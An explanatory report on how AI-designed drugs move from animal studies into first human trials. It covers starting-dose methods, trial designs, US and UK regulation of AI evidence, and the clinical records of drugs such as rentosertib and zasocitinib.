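Researchers also measure how an animal's body absorbs a drug and gets rid of it (pharmacokinetics). S9 calls for only a few measurements before a first cancer trial: the peak level in the blood, the total exposure over time, and the half-life (how long the body takes to clear half of the drug). Fuller studies can run alongside the trial.

The half-life matters because a drug works only while enough of it remains in the body, though tighter binding can partly make up for a short half-life. Suppose the imaginary pill peaks at 160 nanomolar in the patient's cells and has a half-life of six hours. After a day, or four half-lives, the level has fallen to 10 nanomolar. If the pill's Kd is 1 nanomolar, it still occupies ten enzyme molecules out of eleven, and one pill a day is enough. With a Kd of 100 nanomolar, it would occupy only one in eleven, and patients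 would need larger or more frequent doses, with more side effects.

Before the trial, the team has to estimate the drug's half-life in humans from animal studies and experiments with human liver cells. The estimate can be several times too high or too low. Better predictions from AI could help the team choose a candidate and decide how often patients should take it.

### Choosing the first dose

The first dose should be reasonably safe but high enough to have some effect. For small molecules, a common method in S9 is to start at one-tenth of the dose that is severely toxic to 10% of the rodents. The numbers in the following example are hypothetical.

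Suppose 60 milligrams of the imaginary pill per kilogram of body weight is severely toxic to 10% of rats. Small animals clear most drugs faster for their weight than people do, so toxicologists compare doses by body surface area rather than weight. A rat has about one square metre of surface for every 6 kilograms of weight, so its dose is 60 × 6 = 360 milligrams per square metre (mg/m²). A tenth of that is 36 mg/m², or about 60 milligrams for an adult with a surface area of 1.7 square metres. Scaling by weight would give a 70-kilogram adult 420 milligrams, seven times as much.

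The team then compares the proposed human dose of 36 mg/m² with the highest dose that caused no deaths, life-threatening harm or irreversible damage in dogs. Suppose that was 6 mg/kg. A dog has about one square metre of body surface for every 20 kilograms, so this is 120 mg/m². The proposed human dose is well below that, so the dogs' results don't rule it out. But if dogs seem to be the better guide to people, perhaps because they break the drug down in the same way, S9 suggests starting at a sixth of the dogs' dose.

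| | Rats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Dose from the animal study | 60 mg/kg | 6 mg/kg |
| Converted to surface area | 360 mg/m² | 120 mg/m² |
| Safety fraction | One tenth | One sixth |
| Human starting dose | 36 mg/m² | 20 mg/m² |
| For an adult of 1.7 m² | About 60 mg | About 34 mg |

The check matters much more if the dogs are very sensitive to the drug. If they tolerated only 1.5 mg/kg, or 30 mg/m², the rat-based dose of 36 mg/m² would be more than they could safely take. The team would then have to start at a sixth of the dogs' dose, which is 5 mg/m², or about 8.5 mg for an adult.

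Starting that low makes the trial take longer. If the useful dose were 480 milligrams, a trial that doubled the dose each time would reach it in three steps from 60 milligrams but six from 8.5. Each extra step takes at least a month, and the patients on the lowest doses probably get no benefit. A more potent drug can shorten this stage because its useful dose may be closer to the starting dose.

For biologics that stimulate the immune system, S9 recommends considering a more cautious method, which starts from the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect. The first human trial of an antibody that acted on CD28, an immune-cell protein, shows why. Eight healthy men enrolled in the 2006 trial, and six received the antibody within a short time of one another, at a dose that had looked very safe in monkeys. All six became critically ill, though they survived (Bonate, Rogge and colleagues,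 2025, *Sentinel Dosing*).

### What a first cancer trial looks like

Most first cancer trials enrol patients rather than healthy volunteers, as the European Medicines Agency's question-and-answer document *ICH S9 guideline on nonclinical evaluation for anticancer pharmaceuticals* confirms. But some newer drugs that act on a specific target are mild enough to test in healthy people, and *Healthy volunteers in first-in-human oncology drug development for small molecules* (2022) describes how companies can do this. Healthy volunteers are easier to recruit and give cleaner measurements of how the body handles a drug. However, the company first has to do many of the animal and laboratory studies that S9 would have let it postpone, and the trial doesn't show how the drug affects tumours.

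In a traditional design, three patients take the starting dose and doctors watch them for about a month for dose-limiting toxicities, which are side effects serious enough to rule out a higher dose. If none of the three has such a toxicity, three new patients take the next dose. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of the added patients has one. If two or more patients at a dose have a dose-limiting toxicity, the doctors stop raising the dose and usually go back to the one below.

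This method protects patients fairly well, but its estimates are crude.

| True share of patients whom a dose would severely harm | Chance that the trial moves up to the next dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

A dose that severely harms three patients in ten would still pass about half the time. Many newer trials use statistical models that combine the results from every dose, and these usually find the right dose more often. S9 also recommends raising the dose by less than the usual doubling if toxicity rose steeply in animals. The highest dose tested in animals doesn't limit how much patients can be given.

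The trial plan specifies when to stop. A patient normally stops taking the drug if the tumour grows or the side effects become intolerable. If someone dies unexpectedly and the drug may be the cause, the company pauses the whole trial while doctors investigate. Since 2006, companies have commonly given a new drug to one person first and waited before dosing others, a precaution called sentinel dosing. Bonate and colleagues argue that companies should base the decision to use it on each drug's risk, rather than using it routinely.

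By the end, the team should know which side effects to expect and roughly how much of the drug patients can tolerate. For a targeted drug like the imaginary pill, the highest tolerable dose may be more than patients need, because adding more does little once the drug occupies nearly all of the enzyme. So teams often compare two doses in somewhat larger groups before choosing one.

A trial like this seldom proves that a drug helps patients. Suppose tumours shrink in 2 patients out of 20. The true rate could be from about 1% to 32%, and the 20 patients probably had several types of cancer and took different doses. Shrinkage is still useful evidence, because advanced tumours rarely shrink without treatment. It's much harder to tell whether the drug helps patients live longer. If they survive ten months on average, nobody knows how long they would have lived without the drug, and people well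 enough to join a trial tend to live longer than other patients anyway.

Occasionally a drug's effect is so large that its trial doesn't need a comparison group. The FDA first approved Gavreto, which Isomorphic's chief medical officer worked on earlier in his career, because it shrank tumours in more than half of the lung cancer patients with the genetic change it targets. The trial had started as a Phase 1 study and then added many more patients. Isomorphic could hope for a similar result if its first drug also targets a specific mutation.

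### Getting permission in the United States and Britain

In the United States, the trial application contains the company's manufacturing records, animal results and trial plan. The FDA has 30 days to review it and can impose a clinical hold if, for instance, its reviewers think the starting dose is too high. A hold prevents the trial from starting until the company fixes the problem. An ethics committee reviews the trial separately, usually at about the same time. It checks that the risks are reasonable and that the consent form accurately describes how unlikely a patient in a first trial is to benefit.

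Britain introduced new trial rules on 28 April 2026. A company sends a single application to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and an ethics committee, which have at most 30 days to decide, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK clinical trials*. The whole process took an average of 41 days when the rules came in, according to the Health Research Authority's *New UK clinical trials regulations now in force* (2026). Most of the extra time is probably spent waiting for companies to answer questions.

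The best-known of the British reforms is a 14-day review for some Phase 1 trials. Isomorphic mentioned it approvingly to Parliament, but the company almost certainly can't use it for a first trial in cancer patients. The MHRA is limiting the pilot to trials in healthy adult volunteers, with no exceptions, according to Out-Law's *MHRA backs microbiome-based medicines and pilots cut to clinical trial approvals*. The MHRA aims to deliver the first 14-day assessment by the end of 2026, according to its *14-day assessment stepwise implementation programme for Phase 1 clinical trials*.

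The Health Research Authority's *Phase 1 clinical trials* describes a fast-track ethics review for Phase 1 trials in any disease, which may save Isomorphic some time. Britain also authorises some trials automatically, but *Inclusion and exclusion criteria for automatic authorisation* excludes any drug that hasn't completed its first human trial.

Even with approval, a hospital can't start until it has agreed a contract and a budget, trained its staff and checked that its pharmacy can store and prepare the drug. In Britain, the average set-up time for commercial trials fell from 153 days to 100 between early 2025 and early 2026, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Faster clinical trials bring cutting-edge treatments to patients* (2026). That average covers just 24 trials of all kinds, so an early cancer trial could take longer. Cancer centres have also been trying to streamline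 their pharmacy checks since June 2025, through the ECMC Network's *Pharmacy Assurance Pilot*.

On these figures, neither country is clearly faster for a first cancer trial. Since Isomorphic is building its clinical team in Massachusetts, an American trial seems somewhat more likely. A British trial would be easier for outsiders to spot, because the new rules legally require trials to be registered.

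### How regulators treat evidence from AI

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models whose results support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It explicitly excludes drug discovery, so it doesn't apply to AI used to design drugs. The guidance was still a draft on 22 October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Draft Guidance on AI in Drug Development Explained* (2026), and even a final version would not be legally binding.

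Isomorphic could therefore use IsoDDE to find the imaginary pill without having to justify the software to the FDA. The position would change if the company used a prediction as evidence of safety. Suppose it wanted to rely on a model's prediction that the pill won't disturb the heart's rhythm. Under the draft, it would go through seven steps:

1. Define the question, here whether the pill affects heart rhythm.
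2. Define what part the model plays in answering it.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for this purpose.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough.

The third step matters most. The risk depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how serious a mistake would be. If the company also had normal heart recordings from dogs, the prediction would add little and the risk would be low. If it wanted to rely on the prediction instead of the recordings, a mistake could kill a patient, so the FDA would expect much stronger evidence.

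That evidence would include a description of the model, its training data and how the company trained it. Isomorphic could share these details of IsoDDE with the FDA in confidence, but it may prefer to run the ordinary test, which is unlikely to cost much for one drug compared with the rest of the programme.

The FDA has some experience with such evidence. When it published the draft, it said it had seen more than 500 drug submissions with AI components since 2016. Those submissions used AI in many ways, so the number doesn't show how many were for AI-designed molecules.

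In January 2026, the FDA and the EMA jointly published ten principles on AI in drug development. *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* (Bleifer, 2026) points out that they are not formal guidance. Some are fairly concrete. The EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) asks companies to define what each model is for, document where its data came from and keep checking its performance. Others are too vague to change what a company does, such as the principle that AI should align with "ethical and human-centric values".

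It's hard to say when firmer rules will arrive. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner who had promoted AI at the agency, left in 2026, as did its chief AI officer, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Tala Fakhouri, a contact listed in the draft guidance, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led the agency's work on AI. In November the FDA (2026) still described a regulatory framework for AI as "a key priority". The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", after an executive order changed the term across the federal government.

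### Does an AI-designed drug need its own rules?

In its evidence to Parliament, Isomorphic Labs asked the British government to set up a National Commission for the Regulation of AI in Drug Discovery. The commission would produce guidance on how regulators should treat computed evidence, including predicted structures, binding affinities and toxicity. The company wants this guidance in place "before the first wave reaches the clinic". It also asked whether the MHRA has enough staff and expertise to assess AI-designed drugs.

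Isomorphic Labs is concerned with how regulators will treat IsoDDE's predictions when a company includes them in a trial application. Without guidance, it doesn't know whether a good prediction could replace an experiment or whether reviewers would ignore it. A clear answer would help it decide which experiments to run. It was not asking regulators to approve the software itself, which it described as "a research and design tool, not a medical device".

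Still, there is a good argument that AI-designed drugs need no special rules. A regulator needs to know what a molecule does in the body, and a rat study can show that equally well whether a chemist or a computer proposed the molecule. The same tests should catch the software's mistakes. The FDA's decision to leave discovery out of its draft fits this view, as does the fact that other companies' AI-designed drugs have been reaching patients for several years under the ordinary rules. Isomorphic's "first wave" is therefore later than theirs, and Isomorphic's evidence includes no example of a regulator delaying a drug because AI designed it.

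AI may produce unusual molecules with dangers that the standard tests weren't designed to find. This worry is reasonable, and it applies equally to unusual molecules from human chemists. Regulators already deal with it by asking for extra studies when a drug is unlike anything they have seen before.

The case for guidance is much stronger when a prediction would replace a test. A company then has to show that its model is accurate for new molecules, which the existing tests of the drug can't establish. Isomorphic doesn't seem close to showing this for toxicity. It told Parliament that new laboratory methods could supply training data that might "one day" allow reliable predictions of toxicity early in a project. Britain's new trial rules already allow some use of computer simulations, so the MHRA will have to decide how much weight to give them in any case.

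Isomorphic also pointed to the joint FDA and EMA principles as a model for Britain, and told Parliament that they cover drug discovery. The principles list animal and laboratory studies, human trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval, but not discovery. They are therefore a poor precedent for a commission on AI in drug discovery, though a good one for guidance on computed evidence.

The MHRA could probably meet most of the company's request by publishing its own version of the FDA's draft guidance, without a national commission. Staffing may be the bigger problem. If AI lets companies produce many more drug candidates, the MHRA will need more people to review trial applications, even if they contain only ordinary animal studies.

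## How have other AI-designed drugs fared in people?

In January 2020, almost two years before Isomorphic Labs existed, the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner, now called Sumitomo Pharma, announced the first human trial of DSP-1181, an AI-designed pill for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Exscientia's software proposed molecules that would activate a serotonin receptor called 5-HT1A. Chemists made fewer than 350 compounds and had a candidate within a year, a step that the companies said typically takes four and a half years.

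Sumitomo dropped DSP-1181 after Phase 1 because the results didn't meet its criteria. The company didn't publish the details, so the cause is uncertain. The problem was more likely the molecule than its target, 5-HT1A, because a Phase 1 trial could hardly have shown that the target was wrong for the disease.

Later drugs have got further, but the FDA had not approved any AI-designed drug by 18 November 2026, when AIAIAI.FYI last checked its list. These are the most informative cases.

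| Drug | Company | Disease | What software contributed | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia, Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Molecule | Dropped after Phase 1 |
| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | Eczema | Target, some of the molecule | Failed in Phase 2a |
| REC-994 | Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | New use for a known compound | Dropped after Phase 2 |
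| VRG50635 | Verge Genomics | ALS | Target | Failed in an early trial |
| EXS-21546 | Exscientia | Solid tumours | Molecule | Stopped in Phase 1/2 |
| REC-617 | Exscientia, now Recursion | Solid tumours | Molecule | Phase 1/2 |
| IAM1363 | Iambic | HER2-driven cancers | Molecule | Phase 1 |
| Zovegalisib | Relay | Breast cancer | Mostly physics simulation | Phase 3 |
| GB-0895 | Generate Biomedicines | Severe asthma | Improvements to an antibody | Phase 3 |
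| Rentosertib | Insilico | Lung fibrosis | Target and molecule | Phase 3 |
| Zasocitinib | Nimbus, Takeda | Psoriasis | Disputed | Passed Phase 3, under FDA review |

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the fullest test of AI in drug discovery so far, because Insilico Medicine used software both to choose the target and to design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis.

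Insilico's target-finding program, PandaOmics, combined data on genes and proteins in scarred tissue with scientific papers, patents and evidence about ageing, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). One of its searches ranked an enzyme called TNIK first. A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to block TNIK. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how Chemistry42 used the structure of the enzyme's pocket to produce molecules that could form a hydrogen bond with a particular amino acid there. The design also included a water-repelling group to fill the deepest part of the pocket.

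Cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years, and the protein affects several pathways involved in scarring. Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who had no part in the work, said that Insilico had mined the same pathways and datasets as the rest of the field, according to Saintsing's *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*. So the software seems to have picked a good candidate from many plausible ones, which is useful but less dramatic than finding a protein nobody had thought about.

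After safety studies in healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a Phase 2a trial in China. For 12 weeks, 71 patients took either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured forced vital capacity (FVC), the most air a patient can breathe out after a deep breath. FVC falls as the lungs scar.

The 18 patients on the top dose, 60 milligrams once a day, gained an average of 98.4 millilitres (mL) (95% confidence interval: 10.9 to 185.9). The 17 on placebo lost an average of 20.3 mL (−116.1 to 75.6). These figures come from *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own account of the trial. The other two groups took 30 milligrams once or twice a day, and Insilico reports that the effect grew with the dose. Blood levels of a protein linked to scar tissue also fell most in the top-dose group, which is mild evidence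 that the drug was acting on the disease itself.

The top dose and placebo groups differed by 118.7 mL. That would be a large benefit, since untreated patients lose roughly 200 mL a year. But a rough calculation from the two intervals suggests the true difference could be anywhere from about −10 to 250 mL, so the trial can't quite rule out that the drug has no benefit for the lungs.

A single patient may have changed the result by a third. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* reported an average loss of 62.3 mL in the placebo group when Insilico first announced the result in November 2024, but the published figure is 20.3 mL. Insilico also ran an analysis that left out one placebo patient, whose two readings before treatment differed by more than 600 mL. Removing one person from a group of 17 would change the average from −20.3 to −62.3 mL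 if that person had gained about 650 mL during the trial, so the earlier figure probably excluded this patient. Insilico was right to include everyone in the published result, but the placebo average isn't very reliable if one odd reading can triple it.

Dropout was also higher on the top dose, where only 12 of 18 patients finished the trial, compared with 88% of the placebo group (Buntz, 2025, *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*). If the patients who left were doing worse than those who stayed, the top dose will look better than it is. Insilico estimated the missing readings statistically, but its method assumes that they followed the same pattern as the recorded ones. Across the trial, seven patients stopped because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, an older IPF drug.

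About half the patients were taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, the other older drug, and it's unclear whether rentosertib helps people who already take one of them. Buntz reports that top-dose patients who took neither gained 187.8 mL. If the top-dose group was split evenly, the others must have gained only about 9 mL, since the group's average was 98.4 mL. *AI Meets IPF* describes both halves as improving, which is technically consistent with a 9 mL gain. Cruwys told Saintsing that he would want an explanation for the lack of added benefit before anyone ran a larger trial.

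Insilico went straight to Phase 3, skipping the mid-sized Phase 2b trial that would normally come next, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The first patient took the drug in September 2026. The trial is to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and compare rentosertib with placebo for a year. The main measure is how fast FVC declines. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, notes that the design resembles that of the trial that led to the approval of another IPF drug, nerandomilast, in October 2025. The new trial tests rentosertib on its own, so it won't resolve Cruwys's question about combinations.

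The trial is rather small for this disease. Suppose half the patients take the drug, and patients' yearly declines have a standard deviation of 300 mL. A drug that slowed the decline by 110 mL a year, roughly nintedanib's effect in its own trials, would pass about nine times in ten. Nerandomilast slowed it by about 70 mL, mostly in patients already taking an older drug, and a drug with that effect would pass only a little more than half the time. A failure could therefore mean that rentosertib has a modest effect that the trial did not detect.

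Drugs with better early evidence than this have also failed in IPF. The antibody pamrevlumab clearly slowed the loss of lung function in a Phase 2 trial of 103 patients that lasted almost a year, but it failed in Phase 3 in 2023.

The main results of rentosertib's Phase 3 trial are expected in October 2029, according to its registry entry. Insilico has also been running a smaller American trial, planned for 60 patients, which would help show whether the drug works outside China, where all the Phase 2a patients reported on so far lived.

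### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib has by far the best results of any drug described as AI-designed. It is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, an immune disease that causes red, scaly patches on the skin. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese company Takeda paid $4 billion upfront for it after a mid-stage trial, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda bets $4B upfront on Nimbus' phase 3-ready prospect*.

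In two Phase 3 trials of zasocitinib, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Takeda then tested the drug against deucravacitinib, a pill that blocks the same enzyme, TYK2. Bristol Myers Squibb sells it as Sotyktu. Skin cleared completely in 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9% on deucravacitinib (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). That is one more patient with completely clear skin for every four or five who took zasocitinib instead of the older pill. Side effects were similar. Few new drugs are tested against their closest competitor before approval, and a margin this large is impressive.

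The approval of Sotyktu (deucravacitinib) in 2022 had already shown that blocking TYK2 treats psoriasis, but blocking TYK2's close relatives can cause serious side effects. BioPharma Dive reports that Nimbus argued its molecule, zasocitinib, was more selective, so patients could safely take higher doses. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* estimates from modelling that zasocitinib inhibits TYK2 by about 91%, and the standard dose of deucravacitinib by 24% over a day. Linda Stein Gold, who led the head-to-head trial, attributed the result to selectivity and to how long the drug keeps working.

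So a better molecule against a known target produced a clear benefit for patients. Isomorphic hopes for this kind of success, but people dispute whether AI deserves the credit for it.

World Pharma Today writes that Nimbus found the compound "with the help of AI". Dermatology Times interviewed three experts who saw its design as an example of what AI can do. Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research, has declined to call it the first approved AI drug. IntuitionLabs, which publishes reviews of AI in the drug industry, also notes that the work relied on physics-based chemistry.

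The physics simulations came largely from Schrödinger, the software company that co-founded Nimbus. Schrödinger makes FEP+, the program Isomorphic used as a benchmark for IsoDDE. FEP+ doesn't learn from examples, and most researchers wouldn't call it AI. Nimbus combined the simulations with machine learning, which makes it practical to assess thousands of compounds. A team can simulate a few hundred, train a model on the results, use the model to estimate the rest, and then simulate the most promising ones.

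On balance, "AI-assisted" is a fair description of Nimbus's drug, but "AI-designed" overstates AI's role. If physics simulation counted as AI, so would much of the computer-aided chemistry of the past thirty years, and the first AI drug would have been approved long ago. Nimbus could change this judgment by showing that most of the important choices came from its learned models rather than from the simulations or the chemists.

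If accurate predictions of binding helped Nimbus make a more selective drug, they could help Isomorphic too, whether or not Nimbus's software is called AI. But Nimbus picked a target that another company's drug had already validated, and Isomorphic may have chosen harder ones.

### Failures and withdrawals

BenevolentAI, a London company, had one of the clearest failures. Its software linked a family of receptors called Trk to both the itching and inflammation of eczema, and the company developed a cream, BEN-2293, to block them. In a Phase 2a trial of 91 patients, with results released in April 2023, the cream was safe but relieved neither symptom better than a placebo. Trk was probably the wrong target, though too little of the drug may have got through the skin. BenevolentAI announced soon afterwards that it would cut about half its staff.

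REC-994 also failed, but AI had been used to find a new use for the molecule, not to design it. Recursion, an American company, photographs diseased cells under a microscope and trains software to spot compounds that make them look healthy again. It used this method to find that an old laboratory compound might treat cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. In a year-long Phase 2 trial, 62 patients took one of two doses or a placebo. The drug was safe, and in early scans the clusters seemed to shrink at the higher dose. Longer follow-up didn't confirm this, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

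The company was cutting costs after merging with Exscientia, but the results alone justified stopping. It had wrongly assumed that a compound that makes cells look normal in a dish would also help patients. That mistake has little bearing on Isomorphic, which starts with a chosen protein and designs a new molecule for it.

Verge Genomics used AI to find a target for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Its drug, VRG50635, didn't get past an early trial, and *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists it among the field's high-profile setbacks. The target is again the most likely reason for the failure, although nearly every ALS drug has failed, including those whose targets came from decades of ordinary research.

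Sometimes a drug stalls because its developer lacks money. BenevolentAI's pill for ulcerative colitis, BEN-8744, completed a Phase 1 trial in healthy volunteers in 2024 with no serious safety problems. But the company was short of money by then and wanted a partner to pay for the next trial. It left the Amsterdam stock exchange in 2025 without having started that trial. Isomorphic is unlikely to lose a drug this way while it has billions of dollars to spend.

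In the three clinical failures, the software had mostly helped choose what to treat and how, and the choice turned out to be wrong. The molecules seem to have been reasonably safe. Isomorphic's software designs molecules, so these failures are weak evidence against it, though a bad target could make its drugs fail too.

### Cancer drugs

Isomorphic plans to test its cancer drugs first, so other companies' cancer trials are the closest comparison. The most discouraging for a company that designs molecules is the trial of EXS-21546, another Exscientia drug. Tumours can protect themselves by releasing adenosine, a chemical that switches off immune cells through a receptor called A2A. EXS-21546 blocks that receptor. Exscientia designed it with AI, tested it in healthy volunteers and then began a trial in patients with kidney and lung cancer.

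Exscientia stopped the trial in October 2023 after concluding that the dose needed to block the receptor adequately would be too close to a harmful one. The failure was due partly to the target, which seems to need almost complete blocking, and partly to the molecule, since a cleaner one might have had a wider margin. Exscientia could predict how well the drug would bind, but it learned how much patients would need only after human testing had begun.

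Exscientia's next cancer drug, now Recursion's REC-617, has done a little better. It blocks CDK7, an enzyme that helps cells divide, and the company made just 136 compounds to find it. Recursion reported the first results in December 2024, from fewer than 20 patients with various advanced cancers. One patient with ovarian cancer had a partial response that lasted more than six months, and four others' tumours stopped growing for a time. These results justify continuing the trial, but many cancer drugs have done as well at this stage and never reached the market.

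Iambic Therapeutics, in San Diego, is the company most like Isomorphic. It has its own AI model for predicting how small molecules bind to proteins, and used its software to design IAM1363, a pill that blocks the cancer-driving protein HER2. Iambic started giving the drug to patients in 2024, less than two years after the project began. HER2 is one of the best-understood targets in cancer, so the trial mainly tests the molecule itself, such as whether it can reach tumours in the brain and spare a closely related protein that causes rashes and diarrhoea when a drug blocks it. By 2025 Iambic had reported some tumour shrinkage.

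The cancer drug with the strongest results is zovegalisib, from Relay Therapeutics, Ben Wolf's previous employer. Many breast cancers have a mutation in an enzyme called PI3Kα. An older drug, alpelisib, blocks both the mutated enzyme and the normal one, which helps the body respond to insulin, so patients' blood sugar can rise dangerously. Relay used a supercomputer to simulate how the enzyme moves and found a pocket away from the usual binding site. It used that pocket to design zovegalisib, which mainly affects the mutated form.

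In an early trial, patients who took zovegalisib at the main dose with a hormone drug went a median of about ten months before their cancer got worse. The trial had no comparison group, so Relay started a Phase 3 trial in 2025 against capivasertib, an approved drug that acts on the same pathway. Zovegalisib's discovery relied mainly on physics simulation and laboratory measurements, so its claim to be AI-designed is weak, and no stronger than zasocitinib's. It is still a useful guide to what Isomorphic might attempt, because the company has emphasized IsoDDE's ability to find hidden pockets.

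None of these drugs offers much support for Murdoch's hope of being sure a drug will work before testing it. The drugs with good early results were aimed at targets that researchers already knew to drive the disease.

New trials of AI-designed molecules have become fairly routine. Insilico told Buntz in June 2025 that it had nominated 22 candidates and that 10 had reached the clinical stage. By July 2026 it had 31 candidates, regulators had cleared 13 of them for human trials, and eight were in Phase 1. It says each project takes 12 to 18 months to reach a candidate and its chemists make only 60 to 200 molecules per project. In 2026 Insilico got clearance to test an inhaled form of rentosertib, according to Pharmacally's *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Developed Rentosertib into Inhalation Trial*. Inhaling the drug should put more of it in the lungs and less in the rest of the body, which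 might spare the liver.

Insilico has already taken about a dozen AI-designed drugs into human trials, so Isomorphic's first trial will be notable mainly for the company behind it.

### When the first approval might come

The FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). It is giving the drug a priority review, which is faster than a standard review. Takeda's application is based on Phase 3 data from nearly 3,000 patients, so approval seems likely.

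The next candidates better fit the label "AI-designed" but are years behind. Generate Biomedicines' asthma antibody, GB-0895, is in two Phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people, with main results expected in late 2028 or early 2029. Like zasocitinib, it acts on a target that an approved drug had already validated. Generate used AI to improve the antibody so that patients would need an injection only every six months. If the trials succeed, they will show that AI can make a drug more convenient and perhaps stronger. Rentosertib's results are due even later, and one of its lead investigators expects approval three or four years after Phase 3 starts if all goes well.

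The first approval has already happened if we count existing drugs for which AI suggested a new use but which it didn't design. In February 2020, BenevolentAI used its software to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. It suggested baricitinib, an Eli Lilly arthritis pill that chemists had designed years earlier without BenevolentAI's help. In a trial of about 1,500 hospital patients, 8% of those who took it died within 28 days, compared with 13% on placebo. The FDA approved it for COVID-19 in May 2022, and it has probably saved more lives than all the other drugs in this section combined.

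## Can better-designed molecules make trials succeed more often?

Better-designed molecules can probably make trials succeed more often, but success would still be far from the near certainty that Isomorphic's leaders hope for. About 8% of the drugs that enter human trials win approval, and better molecules might double that. Raising the rate much further would require picking the right target nearly every time. That depends on understanding diseases, which molecular design does little to improve.

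### What Isomorphic hopes for

Colin Murdoch wanted to raise the chance of success from 10% to near certainty before a trial begins. Demis Hassabis has talked more about speed. In January 2024 he told the Financial Times that he wanted to cut the discovery stage from an average of five years to two, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind Spin-off Aims To Halve Drug Discovery Times Following Big Pharma Deals*. By September 2025 he hoped it would take months, or "perhaps even faster", according to Bloomberg Law.

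He also wants to produce "dozens of drugs each year", a figure he gave in January 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Inside Big Pharma and VC’s big bet on AI*). The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year from the whole industry, so this would be extraordinary if he meant approved drugs, but much less so if he meant candidates ready for testing.

Vince Hankes of Thrive Capital, one of Isomorphic's investors, told Fortune that nobody would want to fly in a plane designed by hand, "but all of our drugs are designed like that". Engineers simulate a wing until they are confident it will hold. If software could predict a molecule's behaviour as reliably, chemists could find most of its faults before testing it in people.

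The company's case is most persuasive for proteins that nobody has managed to drug. Isomorphic Labs says in *Our Tech* that it takes on "historically challenging targets", and Lichtenberg reports that its partnerships with Lilly and Novartis focus on mutated proteins common in pancreatic, lung and colorectal cancer.

KRAS, a protein often mutated in all three, long went without a drug because no suitable molecule existed, even though the biology was fairly clear. Researchers learned in the early 1980s that KRAS mutations drive cancer, but the protein's surface is so smooth that nobody found a usable pocket for three decades. In 2013 a team in San Francisco found one in a single mutant form, and in 2021 the FDA approved sotorasib, the first drug to use it. Software that found such a pocket twenty years earlier could have helped many patients.

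Sotorasib also shows that the benefit can be modest even when a molecule reaches the right target. In its Phase 3 trial, it held lung cancer back for a median of 5.6 months, compared with 4.5 months on chemotherapy, partly because tumours develop ways to grow despite the blocked protein.

### Why drugs fail

Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro, writes in a 2026 essay that we don't understand human biology well enough to expect quick cures (discussed in Shaywitz, 2026, *AI in Drug R&D*). Koller divides the work into finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to patients. AI has made most of its visible progress on the second step, which she compares to getting very good at making keys, often for the wrong locks.

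Koller has a commercial interest in this view. insitro's business is working to understand disease, which its *Introducing Deep Phenotype* calls "the fundamental bottleneck". But people outside the company agree with her. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, also says the choice of target is the main constraint, though she is promoting her own way of choosing targets.

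The evidence mostly supports them. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to Koller's essay, collects the main studies. One, led by Thomas Hwang, followed 640 new drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008. Just over half failed, 57% of them because they didn't work well enough, 17% because they weren't safe, and 22% for commercial or funding reasons. John Arrowsmith found a similar pattern in Phase 3 failures from 2007 to 2010, where 66% were due to poor efficacy and 21% to safety problems. In Phase 2, poor efficacy accounted for 51% of failures.

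A drug can show poor efficacy even when its target is right, however. If the imaginary lung cancer pill fails to shrink tumours, the tumours may not need the enzyme, or they may need it but too little of the drug got into them. It's also possible that the drug works, but the trial was too small or enrolled the wrong patients. A better molecule could fix only the problem of too little drug getting into the tumours. Nobody has measured how many efficacy failures this problem causes, because researchers rarely measure how much of a drug reaches the diseased tissue.

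The industry has already fixed one big fault in its molecules. In 1991, about 40% of failures happened because the body absorbed a drug badly or cleared it too fast. Companies began to test for this early, and by 2000 the share had fallen to about 10%. Yet roughly nine in ten drugs still failed, and lack of efficacy was the cause as often as before. This is probably the best historical evidence against expecting too much from better molecules, but it isn't conclusive, because companies may have moved on to harder diseases over the same years.

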